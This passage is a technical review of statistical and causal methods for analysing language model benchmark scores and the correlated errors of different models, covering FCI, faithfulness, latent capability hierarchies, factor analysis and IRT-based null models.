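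*Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLEAR, a test for language model evaluation. It can show, for example, whether an answer's content helps predict a judge's rating once the answer's length is known. The analyst predicts the rating from length alone, then links each answer to those with the most similar content. If linked answers tend to have prediction errors of the same sign, content helps predict the rating. The links form a graph that represents similarities, not causes. CLEAR needs an accurate prediction from length but none from content, which is much harder to model. In exchange, it tests only whether content changes the average rating. It also assumes independent observations, so using several answers from one model could cause the same problem as using several fine-tunes of one base model.

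### Search algorithms with known hidden variables

FCI combines many such tests, so its errors are hard to calculate by hand. Blöbaum and colleagues measured them in an experiment that compared FCI with FoundCause, their neural network, and with CDFM, another network trained on simulated data. They removed variables from datasets with known causal graphs and checked which pairs each method flagged as having a hidden common cause. FCI flags a pair by giving it a bidirected edge.

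Each method's F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that really have a hidden common cause) and recall (the share of pairs with a hidden common cause that the method flags). A perfect score is 1.

| Setting | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 simulated datasets from FoundCause's training generator, each with 500 samples and 10 to 30 observed variables | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
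| Five partly synthetic networks, with 15% of variables hidden, chosen among those with several effects | 0.202 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| 14 benchmark datasets, with a random 15% of variables hidden | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

FCI did best in the second setting, where about half of its flags were right (precision 0.48), but it found only one in seven of the confounded pairs (recall 0.14). In the third setting, fewer than 2% of pairs had a hidden common cause, and more than 90% of every method's flags were false. FoundCause's lead there came from two datasets, and without them its average was 0.031, the lowest of the three.

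Some of FCI's misses are not errors, because a correct FCI output never has a bidirected edge between a variable and its ancestor, even if the two are confounded. In the simulated datasets, 493 of the 1,039 confounded pairs had an ancestor relation. But leaving out all pairs with an ancestor relation raised FCI's F1 only from 0.197 to 0.209 in those datasets, and from 0.202 to 0.228 in the partly synthetic networks.

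Another reason is that the scoring counted an edge with a circle as unflagged, although a circle means that FCI left that end of the edge undetermined. The Fisher test probably contributed too, since Blöbaum and colleagues used it on every dataset, including those with discrete variables. On one of the partly synthetic networks, FCI scored 0.260 and FoundCause 0.066. On the nonlinear version of that network, FCI fell to 0.164 and FoundCause rose to 0.422.

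Blöbaum and colleagues then restored the hidden variables to the 14 benchmark datasets and ran FCI and FoundCause again. FCI should have been able to hold the common causes fixed and drop its flags, but it still flagged 5.0% of the same pairs, compared with 5.4% when the causes were hidden. FoundCause flagged 19.0%, compared with 19.2%. On average, then, neither method's flags distinguished a hidden common cause from one already in the data.

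This matters less for a table of scores from frozen models, because no score can be the common cause of two others, but it matters a lot to an auditor who adds columns for parameter count or base model to see whether they account for the dependence. FCI also has the more basic problem, described earlier, that it can flag nothing if one factor affects every score.

### How often effects nearly cancel

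FCI also needs faithfulness, which Wermuth rejects as a general assumption. In the processes Wermuth studies, each variable's dependence on earlier ones can take any strength, regardless of the strengths elsewhere. Faithfulness restricts how these strengths relate to one another by excluding combinations that cancel. Wermuth sees no general reason for this restriction and reports that near-cancellations are frequent in data analyses.

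The usual reply is that exact cancellation is rare. Wermuth and Cox accept that a distribution picked at random from a suitable family will be faithful, but argue that researchers who already know some of the effects are not working with a randomly picked distribution.

A test with a limited sample cannot distinguish a small correlation from zero, so it can miss two hidden causes whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose one hidden cause contributes 0.36 to the correlation between two scores, and a second contributes an amount between −0.36 and 0.36, with every value equally likely. The probability that they cancel exactly is zero. With 100 models, however, the Fisher test will probably miss any correlation below about 0.20, which occurs in 27% of cases. That share falls to 9% with 1,000 models and 3% with 10,000. At the size of most score tables, near-cancellation is therefore a bigger concern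 than exact cancellation.

*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) studies the stronger assumption that search algorithms need in practice, that no partial correlation is close to zero unless the graph makes it exactly zero. A large share of the possible combinations of effect strengths can violate this assumption. With many variables, it is restrictive even for trees, graphs with only one path between any two variables.

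Part of the difficulty is that there are many chances for a violation. Twelve benchmarks form 66 pairs, each with 1,024 possible conditioning sets, which gives 67,584 partial correlations. Some of these can be close to zero even if no effects oppose each other, as in the last row of the first table, and FCI removes an edge after a single failure to reject independence.

*Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) examines a weaker assumption, which restricts only triples of variables with an edge between each pair. This helps little with score tables in which every benchmark depends on every other, because the assumption then restricts every triple.

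An evaluator who draws a DAG from knowledge of how the data arose does not have to infer its edges from thousands of tests, but checking an independence that the DAG implies is still subject to the same sample-size limits. If the estimated correlation between two scores is zero across 100 independent models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.20, so both scores could still load 0.44 on a hidden common cause.

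## Observed benchmark scores across many models

Public leaderboards often cover far more than a hundred models, so sample size is less of an obstacle. An analyst can treat the benchmarks as variables and the models as units and look for a MAG, a PAG or a summary graph, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published such a graph. CLEAR, the test from Liu and colleagues, checks a form of conditional independence in evaluation data, but its units are individual answers rather than models. The work with the closest aim is by Jin and colleagues, who look for causal arrows between the hidden capabilities behind the six Open LLM Leaderboard scores.

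### Score patterns differ between base models

The six benchmarks are IFEval, BBH, MuSR, MMLU-Pro, the hardest level of MATH, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Jin and colleagues began with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the scores that account for the most variance. Across all 4,576 models, the first three components account for 76%, 15% and 6% of the variance, so three numbers per model capture most of the variation in the scores.

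They then inferred each model's base model from its name and, where that was not enough, from its architecture and parameter count. They repeated the analysis for each of the eight most common base models and measured how far apart the resulting three-component subspaces were, with 0 meaning identical. The subspaces for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were at most 0.03 apart. Those for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were 0.23 to 0.36 away from those five. An analysis of the whole leaderboard mixes these different subspaces.

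The difference matters for prediction. Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B and predicted them from the remaining data, with three benchmarks always fully known. For 19 of the 20 possible choices of those three, the error was smaller than with the whole leaderboard when they used only other Qwen2.5-14B models, although this meant discarding most of the data.

### How Hierarchical Component Analysis works

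Jin and colleagues assume that each model has three hidden capabilities and that every benchmark score is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights whatever the base model. The base model influences all three capabilities. Among the fine-tuned versions of one base model k, each capability depends linearly on the earlier ones and on an independent source of its own. If x holds the scores, z the capabilities and ε the sources, then

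x = G z  and  ε = Bₖ z

Bₖ is lower triangular (zero above the diagonal) because no capability depends on a later one. Let H be the matrix that recovers the capabilities from the scores, so that z = H x and ε = BₖH x. Hierarchical Component Analysis (HCA) estimates H and every Bₖ in three steps:

1. For each base model, independent component analysis finds three weighted sums of the scores that are as independent of one another as possible. Their weights form the matrix Mₖ = BₖH, but with its rows in an unknown order.
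2. If the order is right, the first row of every Mₖ is a multiple of the first row of H. HCA removes from each second row the part that lies along the first row. The remainders must again point in one direction for all base models, and that direction gives the second row of H. The third row follows in the same way.
3. HCA tries every combination of row orders, of which there are 1,296 for three capabilities and four base models. It refits each Bₖ and keeps the combination whose sources come closest to being independent.

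Step 1 fails if the sources are normal, because independent normal variables of equal variance stay independent under any rotation, so many sets of weights fit the data equally well. Step 2 works only if the strengths with which the capabilities influence one another differ between base models. If all the Bₖ were equal, any row order would fit as long as it was the same for every base model.

m-separation uses neither the shape of the distributions nor differences between groups of models. HCA can therefore draw arrows where FCI would return only circles, but the arrows depend on linearity, independent non-normal sources and a constant G. Ng and colleagues describe this as the usual price of identifying hidden variables: the methods that do so typically add parametric assumptions.

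### Three capabilities on four base models

HCA fitted best when Jin and colleagues dropped Qwen2-7B from the five similar base models. In the worst-fitting of the remaining four, an average of 4% of each source's variance came from the other sources; a perfect fit would give 0%. Because they compared subsets and kept one with a low error, this figure makes the fit look somewhat better than it is.

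The first capability follows BBH closely (R² = 0.94), the second follows IFEval (0.90) and the third is almost identical to the MATH score (1.00). Jin and colleagues interpret them as general capability, instruction following and advanced mathematical reasoning, in that causal order. The estimated effects are:

| Base model | General → instructions | General → maths | Instructions → maths | Instructions → maths, six base models |
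|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

The last column comes from a second analysis, which added Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. These have only 65 and 94 fine-tuned versions, compared with more than 150 for each of the original four. The second and third capabilities kept their meaning, and the effect of instruction following on maths stayed positive. But the first capability changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between general reasoning and the more specialised skills. Jin and colleagues suggest that two different combinations of scores both come close to satisfying step 2, so small errors determine which one HCA picks as the root.

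Other checks also leave the top of the hierarchy in doubt. When the team removed models that scored worse on average than their own base model, the worst error rose from 4% to 13%. The effect of general capability on instruction following then ranged from 2.35 for Qwen2.5-7B to −0.18 for Qwen2.5-14B. The team also applied HCA to three mathematics subjects within MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. HCA placed college mathematics at the root, ahead of elementary and high-school mathematics, an order the team calls counterintuitive. If the hierarchy reflects skills that build on one another, elementary mathematics should come first.

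### The MAG that this model implies

Suppose first that the base model is unobserved. The six scores then share hidden capabilities, no score influences another, and the MAG has a bidirected edge between each of the 15 pairs. Recording the base model adds six arrows, one from it to each score:

base model → each score,  and  score ↔ score for all 15 pairs

The bidirected edges remain because fine-tuning also changes the capabilities, which are still hidden. Every pair of variables has an edge in both graphs, so the graphs imply no conditional independence that could be used to test the model. The summary graphs have the same edges, so they provide no test either.

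Something that varies between fine-tuned versions of the same base model must affect several scores at once. The weights that Jin and colleagues estimated imply correlations of 0.37 to 0.62 between general capability and instruction following within the four base models. If the base model were the only common cause, the 15 bidirected edges would disappear, and any two scores would be independent among fine-tuned versions of one base model.

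The model does constrain the number of dimensions. Six scores that depend only on three capabilities should lie exactly in a three-dimensional subspace, a requirement similar in spirit to the vanishing tetrads of a single factor. Jin and colleagues found that their subspace reproduces four of the benchmarks almost perfectly but fits GPQA and MuSR less well.

A missing arrow between capabilities would provide another possible test, but HCA's estimates cannot establish that an arrow is missing. The estimated direct effect of general capability on maths is close to zero for both Llama models, which suggests a chain in which these two are independent given instruction following. The theorem behind HCA assumes that every earlier capability may influence every later one, and it identifies each capability only up to a mixture with the earlier ones. Adding some general capability to the maths factor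 therefore gives an equally valid solution with a different direct effect. A more involved procedure can detect missing arrows in theory, but Jin and colleagues did not use it because their model fits only approximately.

A different latent-variable model does imply independences that public data could test. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give each model family, such as Llama 3, a hidden vector α. A model's abilities are then

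θ = α + βᵀx

where x contains observed features such as parameter count and number of training tokens. Given θ, the scores on different benchmarks are independent. Since every member of a family has the same α, fixing the family and the features in x also fixes θ. A MAG over the scores, the family and those features therefore has no edges between scores.

Fine-tuned versions of one base model have the same family, size and pretraining data, so this statistical model predicts that their scores are uncorrelated. The correlations from Jin and colleagues suggest that this prediction is wrong. Either fine-tuned versions do not belong in one family in the intended sense, or θ needs an extra term for each model.

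### Does instruction tuning improve maths?

An experiment can supply edges that a leaderboard lacks. Suppose a developer randomly assigns each model an amount of instruction data, t, and BBH depends only on general capability. Under the proposed hierarchy, t affects IFEval and MATH but is independent of BBH. If maths ability influenced instruction following and not the reverse, t would also be independent of MATH.

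Jin and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment. They fine-tuned four base models on the prompts from IFEval, which their blog post puts at roughly 500 examples, with responses written by GPT-4. The scores below are percentages before and after:

| Base model | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 |
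| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 |

BBH scores changed by at most three points, as the hierarchy predicts. MATH scores rose only for the two Qwen models. The blog post also reports a gain for Llama-3-8B, but the paper's figures do not show one.

The hierarchy also predicts the size of the gains. In the fitted model, the instruction-following capability is 0.93 times the IFEval score plus 0.77 times the MATH score, minus smaller multiples of the other four benchmark scores. The expected MATH gains come from applying these weights to the measured changes and then applying the effects from the four-base analysis. They are roughly 9 to 12 points for Llama-3-8B and both Qwen models, while the actual gains were 0, 5 and 3 points.

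The shortfall does not refute the hierarchy. The team trained the models on IFEval's own prompts, so part of the rise in IFEval scores may reflect familiarity with the test rather than better instruction following in general. Fine-tuning may also have directly damaged mathematical ability, which would hide a benefit. But the same flaws weaken the evidence from the Qwen gains, and there is only one result per base model, so the variation between repeats is unknown. The experiment is weak evidence for an arrow from instruction following to maths in Qwen models, and it does not support one in the other two.

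### From three factors to one general factor

Most research on hidden causes of benchmark scores uses factor analysis, which explains the correlations between scores by a few unobserved factors but does not test whether one factor influences another. According to Kearns, Burnell and colleagues were the first to apply it to language models, in 2023. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension accounted for the most shared variance and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. The factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, which they attributed to the small sample.

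In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used 591 language models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Kearns recounts that they expected to find separate factors resembling human cognitive abilities, but could not get a factor model of that kind to fit acceptably. Their final factor model has a general factor, which accounts for about 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

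Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, comes closer to a graph with bidirected edges. The analysis starts with one general factor and then allows selected pairs of benchmarks to have correlated residuals, meaning that they share something beyond that factor. In the graph, a bidirected edge joins each such pair, in addition to the arrows from the general factor. The model implies that all other pairs are independent given the factor, which can be tested against the data.

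In the first version of the leaderboard, with 3,792 models, loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.65 to nearly 1, but the one-factor model fit poorly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit for which values below 0.08 are acceptable, was 0.30. Adding two residual correlations reduced it only to 0.21. These were 0.40 between MMLU and GSM8K (school maths) and −0.56 between HellaSwag (common sense) and TruthfulQA (resistance to popular misconceptions). One general factor therefore summarises the six scores well but does not adequately explain all the correlations among them.

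For the second version, Federiakin analysed 1,543 models twice, once with raw scores and once with scores corrected for guessing on four of the six benchmarks. Both analyses reached an acceptable fit, but with different residual correlations:

| Pair | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MuSR | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IFEval and MuSR | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| MATH and MMLU-Pro | 0.21 | Not added |
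| IFEval and GPQA | −0.21 | Not added |
| IFEval and MATH | 0.12 | Not added |
| BBH and MuSR | Not added | 0.23 |
| GPQA and MMLU-Pro | Not added | 0.18 |

Only two of the seven pairs appear in both. Federiakin suggests that random noise in the raw scores can hide the meaningful pattern. The measurement scale is another likely reason. The analysis uses the logit of each score, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and subtracting the guessing baseline moves many scores towards 0%. An edge that depends on whether the baseline is subtracted is a poor basis for inferring a hidden common cause. The search procedure creates further uncertainty because at each step it adds the correlation that most improves the fit to the same data.

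Kearns makes the more basic criticism that factor models leave out scale, which influences nearly every score, so the dominant factor appears to be a stand-in for model size. Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model in which size influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores with some measurement error. This model fitted Open LLM Leaderboard data better than ordinary factor analysis on indices that penalise complexity, and it removed the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than scaling-law models, which allow for size but not measurement error.

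The improvement is evidence that size belongs in the graph. It is harder to establish whether the remaining capabilities are real, because a factor model can predict new benchmarks well either when its factors correspond to distinct skills or when they summarise training choices that also raise scores on those benchmarks.

### Which explanations can public data rule out?

General capability, scale, base model, a shared answer format and contamination (test questions in the training data) could each make benchmark scores correlate. Public data allow an analyst to hold only some of them fixed:

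| Suspected cause | What public data provide | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | An inferred label for 3,360 of 4,576 models | Which property of the base model matters |
| Scale | Parameter counts, and training tokens for well-documented base models | How well these measure effective scale |
| Skill at an answer format | The format of each benchmark | Each model's skill at that format |
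| Contamination | Upload dates, a crude proxy | Which models saw which questions |
| General capability | The scores themselves | Any measure independent of the scores |

The base model is the most useful of these because comparing only its fine-tuned versions also holds parameter count, architecture, pretraining data and any test questions in that data fixed. If two scores became independent in this comparison, the analyst could attribute their overall correlation to these factors together, but not to any one of them. The fine-tuned versions are still not independent units, since developers often fine-tune or merge one another's models.

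Scale alone does not seem to explain the strongest correlations. Jin and colleagues predicted the scores of officially released models from estimated pretraining compute and whether the model was fine-tuned. These accounted for 57% of the variance in BBH, 60% in MMLU-Pro and 18% in MuSR. If nothing else affected both BBH and MMLU-Pro scores, their correlation could be at most √(0.57 × 0.60), or 0.58. Their rank correlation across the full leaderboard is 0.96. The gap is large, although the two figures come from different sets of models and errors in the compute estimates would make the calculated limit too low.

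Release date is easy to record and overlaps with scale. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time. This 13-point drop is close to the 14.9 points that Zhu found with a newer table. Much of the common variation therefore remains after accounting for later models being better, though 19 models are too few for a precise figure.

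The first principal component of a set of benchmark scores is a weighted sum of those scores, so holding it fixed as a measure of general capability means conditioning on a collider. Krakauer does this with five benchmarks and finds that the remaining correlations average −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general factor. But because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, the average would be about −1/4 even if a single factor explained everything. Departures from that baseline are more informative. MATH and GPQA still have a correlation of +0.59, and GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval have one of +0.53, so these pairs may well share something narrower than general capability.

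Skill at multiple-choice questions varies between models, so it can be a common cause of scores in this kind of table. The answer format itself cannot be one, because every model takes a given benchmark in the same format. One could look for higher residual correlations among multiple-choice benchmarks than between those and the others. Federiakin's corrected scores show three positive residual correlations, all between multiple-choice benchmarks. A shared format skill would produce this pattern, but so would shared demands on knowledge or multi-step reasoning, which is the explanation Federiakin prefers. Giving models the same questions in two formats would separate the two explanations, but the leaderboard contains no such comparison.

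Contamination is the hardest to check. Jin and colleagues found that score patterns differed sharply between models uploaded in 2023 and 2024, with subspaces about 0.26 apart, but were practically identical between 2024 and 2025. They cite earlier research that dates the spread of training on test-like tasks to late 2023. However, new base models appeared over the same period, so the upload date cannot isolate the effect of this training.

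Even among fine-tuned versions of one base model, some developers may have used a dataset containing questions from two benchmarks. Those models would score higher on both, and the table would look the same if the dataset had instead taught a skill that both benchmarks require. Distinguishing these explanations requires training records or an experiment that deliberately adds the questions to the training data.

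## Observed errors of different models on the same questions

Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are easy, so any model has a 90% chance of answering correctly, and half are hard, so the chance is 10%. For any given question, two models answer independently. Each is right on half of the questions, but both are right on 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41%. The covariance of their results is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 and the variance of each model's results is 0.25, so their correctness correlates at 0.64.

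The models are now the variables and the questions are the units, so anything that differs between questions can be a common cause. Difficulty is an obvious candidate, but a MAG over the models would have the same bidirected edge whether the cause was difficulty or overlapping training data. To separate the two, analysts usually choose a null model of expected agreement and measure excess dependence against it. A null model based only on accuracy predicts that the two models are both right or both wrong on 50% of questions. The actual figure is 82%, which is exactly what a null model that includes difficulty predicts.

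Arrows between variables are also possible in this kind of table, because a developer may have trained one model on another's answers. When the variables are one model's benchmark scores, freezing the weights rules out influence between them.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues count only the questions that both models got wrong. The 60% agreement reported earlier came from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. The researchers also examined 349 models on 12,032 questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

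They then used regression to relate each pair's agreement to what the two models had in common:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted agreement for two average models from different companies (and, on Hugging Face, with different architectures) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Same company | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Same base architecture | +0.08 | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.05 | +0.14 |

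On Hugging Face, two models that share neither a company nor an architecture agree 27 percentage points more often than chance. Sharing both adds another 14 points.

Tempting wrong options could account for much of the agreement between unrelated models. If one wrong option on each four-option question attracts three quarters of all errors and the other two split the rest, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong answer 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the time when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a null model that allows for this. For each question, it estimates how often wrong answers coincide among all models outside the pair being tested, and compares the pair's agreement with that rate.

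The effect of accuracy is also ambiguous, because the questions that two strong models both miss differ from those that two weak models both miss. Suppose that 2% of the answer keys are wrong, that every model answers those questions correctly, and that errors elsewhere are independent and random. Two models that miss half of the other questions will agree on 38% of their joint errors. Two models that miss a tenth will agree on 78%, because faulty keys account for most of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty and treats all wrong answers alike.

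The agreement between a few pairs of models is hard to explain by the questions alone. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Other pairs faced the same tempting options and agreed far less. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3. They could be versions of one model, one company could have trained its model on the other's outputs, or the leaderboard could have recorded the same answers twice.

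### Similarity that rises with accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which also takes account of the probabilities that models give to each option:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two answers match if each is drawn from its model's probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that they would match if each model were as likely to be right on one question as on any other and spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies imply.

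"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. It then compared each model with those in its group from other developers, using CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' errors are after adjusting for their accuracy. On both MMLU-Pro and BBH, CAPA rose with accuracy. It rose more steeply among instruction-tuned models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

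Differences in question difficulty can produce a rise like this on their own. With four options per question, the two independent models in the opening example have a CAPA of 0.32. If two models answer independently given the question, CAPA is 0.00 for a weak pair, each right on 35% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones, and 0.23 for a stronger pair, each right on 98% and 40%. The weak models are guessing on nearly everything, so question difficulty hardly affects them.

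Goel and colleagues tested whether question difficulty was a confounder by grouping questions by the share of models that answered correctly. Average similarity was nearly the same at each level, with a slight increase for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. However, they averaged over the model accuracy groups, so their result doesn't show whether similarity still rises with accuracy among questions of equal difficulty. The size of CAPA within a difficulty level also matters more than whether it stays constant across levels, because CAPA should be about zero within each level if the models are independent given difficulty.

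They also tested whether a different architecture makes models less alike, using Falcon3 Mamba, which is not a transformer. The table gives CAPA for models with seven or eight billion parameters:

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and a Llama or Mistral transformer | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
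| Falcon3 transformer and a Llama or Mistral transformer | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The results for base models fit this, since the two Falcon models are the most similar pair. The results for instruction-tuned models fit it less well, because transformers from different companies are more similar to each other than the two Falcon models are. The comparison includes only one Mamba family, which is too few to determine whether the suggestion is correct.

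### Adding difficulty to the null model

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a null model that includes difficulty. They used 72 models on HELM's 14,042 questions and 451 models on 11,994 MMLU-Pro questions from Hugging Face. Their null model comes from item response theory (IRT), which models the chance of a correct answer as a function of the respondent's ability and the question's properties. The chance that model j answers question i correctly is

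pᵢⱼ = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, aᵢ is how sharply the question distinguishes strong models from weak ones, and dᵢ is higher for easier questions. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. After fitting these values, they subtract each predicted probability from the actual result, 1 or 0, and then subtract the model's average residual. If Rᵢⱼ is what remains, the residual correlation between models j and k is

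rⱼₖ = Σ RᵢⱼRᵢₖ / √(Σ Rᵢⱼ² × Σ Rᵢₖ²)

where each sum runs over the questions. For the two models in the opening example, it would be zero if the fit recovered the true probabilities.

The main analysis treats every answer option as a separate item. A model gets an item right by choosing the option if it is correct, or by not choosing it if it is wrong. This gives each tempting wrong option its own difficulty, so the null model can also account for the agreement that such options cause. Treating each whole question as an item gave similar results.

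Jo and colleagues compared four null models: Kim and colleagues' model, Goel and colleagues' model, an IRT model in which every item is equally easy, and the full IRT model. On both leaderboards, they found widespread positive dependence under the first three. Under the full IRT model, the correlations were much weaker, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The method itself causes part of this drop. If the models as a group did better on a question than the fit predicted, fitting would lower the question's estimated difficulty, so the residuals for each question sum to roughly zero across models. As with Krakauer's five benchmarks, this pushes the average correlation below zero, here to about −0.014 for 72 models. An average near zero is therefore not evidence that the models are independent, and only pairs whose correlations stand out from the average are informative.

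The fit can hide the dependence among very similar models. If the only models tested are ten copies of one model, every question is either right for all ten or wrong for all ten. The fit can then describe each question as extremely easy or extremely hard, which leaves almost nothing in the residuals. The dependence becomes visible when ten more models are added that each have an independent 50% chance of getting any question right. About 75% of the twenty models are then right when the copies are right, and about 25% when the copies are wrong, so on each question the copies all have residuals of about +0.25 or all have residuals of about −0.25.

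In two experiments, Jo and colleagues found more dependence between models as they added models of different kinds. In the first, the residual correlations looked like noise with only OpenAI's models from HELM, but increased as the team added models from other companies. The second used models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty random forests showed little dependence when fitted alone, but dependence appeared as the team added two logistic regressions, 15 neural networks and finally 25 artificial models whose success did not depend on the person.

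Jo and colleagues prove that a more varied set of models makes the fit more stable, but the added variety also changes the meaning of difficulty. Some people's incomes are hard to predict from the available data with any method. The artificial models are equally good on everyone, so adding them makes the estimated difficulties more alike. Some of the errors that the forests share because those people are hard to predict may then count as excess dependence. The correlation between two models therefore always depends on which other models are in the fit.

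### A hidden cause can explain any results

Jo and colleagues prove that for any joint distribution of right and wrong results from m models, there is a hidden variable with at most 2ᵐ values that makes the results independent once its value is known.

In the proof, the hidden variable is the complete pattern of results. With three models, one of its values is "right, right, wrong", which occurs as often as that pattern does. Given the pattern, every result is certain, so the results are independent.

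The claim that some hidden common cause exists therefore predicts nothing about a table of results. A hidden variable with two values can explain two models that are always right on the same questions, and another can explain two models that are never right on the same question. To make the claim testable, an analyst has to limit the cause in some way:

- If it is a single kind of difficulty that lowers every model's chance of success, it cannot make two models negatively correlated. A clear negative correlation would refute it.
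- If it has only two values, easy and hard, four models are enough to test it. The hypothesis has nine free parameters: the share of easy questions and each model's success rate on both kinds. The 16 possible patterns of results have 15 free probabilities. With three models, both numbers are seven, and the parameter count gives no equation to test.

IRT's formula limits the cause, but an analyst can loosen that limit by giving each model several abilities. Jo and colleagues fitted versions with one to 64 abilities, and the residual correlations shrank towards zero on both leaderboards as the number of abilities grew. HELM has only 72 models, so 64 abilities is almost one per model. An analyst therefore cannot rely on good fit to choose the number of abilities. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the null model from theory, by deciding which kinds of agreement to treat as expected, and then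 checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

Jo and colleagues used a version with two abilities to examine what the first version had missed. On HELM, the models fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy. This could mean that one ability is enough, or that HELM's models are too similar to reveal anything else. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that did not match accuracy, and an analysis by question type gave no sign that the clusters specialized in different subjects. The clusters seemed to match who had made the models and which family they came from. They conclude that a second ability would hide dependence that should count as excess, and that the Hugging Face models have some excess dependence.

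This is better evidence than a high average correlation, but the match with provenance was judged by eye. The choice of models may also have sharpened the clusters. Jo and colleagues used 451 models. Kim and colleagues also started with 451, but cut the list to 349 so that no individual contributor would dominate.

### Errors that have a direction

Numerical estimates can be too high or too low, and the direction of the error helps separate difficulty from other shared causes. If hard questions only made errors larger, and each model were equally likely to err in either direction, two models' errors would be uncorrelated. A correlation requires something that pushes both models' errors in the same direction.

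In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 estimation questions. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1. They split each answer's error into the average error on that question of the model that gave it and a remainder specific to that answer. The average error on the question typically accounted for 91% of the variance in a model's errors.

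For a given question, the residuals of one model's different answers were uncorrelated, so there was no dependence to explain when repeated answers were the units. When questions were the units, dependence was strong even between models. Two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 using methods less sensitive to extreme values.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with a turning point near a million. Removing this trend still left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between the models' errors. Mistakes in the answer key would also push every model's measured error in the same direction, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answers changed the shared error by only about 5%. Fortuna and Bertalanič say the correlations do not identify the cause, since either similar training text or the way the questions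 were constructed could produce them.

Forecasting errors need a further correction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The same outcome enters every model's error, so an event that nobody could foresee makes all the models wrong in the same direction. The study has no null model for this, but its other figures give a rough estimate. Human forecasters on the same questions had a mean squared error of 0.084. If their forecasts were well calibrated and the models had no additional information, all the models would share that much error variance. Each model's total error variance was about 0.16, so unforeseeable events alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5.

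The observed average was 0.77. Under the same assumptions, the models' departures from the human forecasts would also correlate at about 0.5, so the models seem to share misjudgements as well as bad luck. Some models may have seen the outcomes in their training data, but excluding the 27% of questions on which all three were confident and right gave an average of 0.78.

Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar problem. Twenty models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and each model's error was its rating minus a human's. These errors correlated at about 0.65 for typical models from different companies, but an unusual human rating shifts both models' errors in the same direction, which can raise the correlation.

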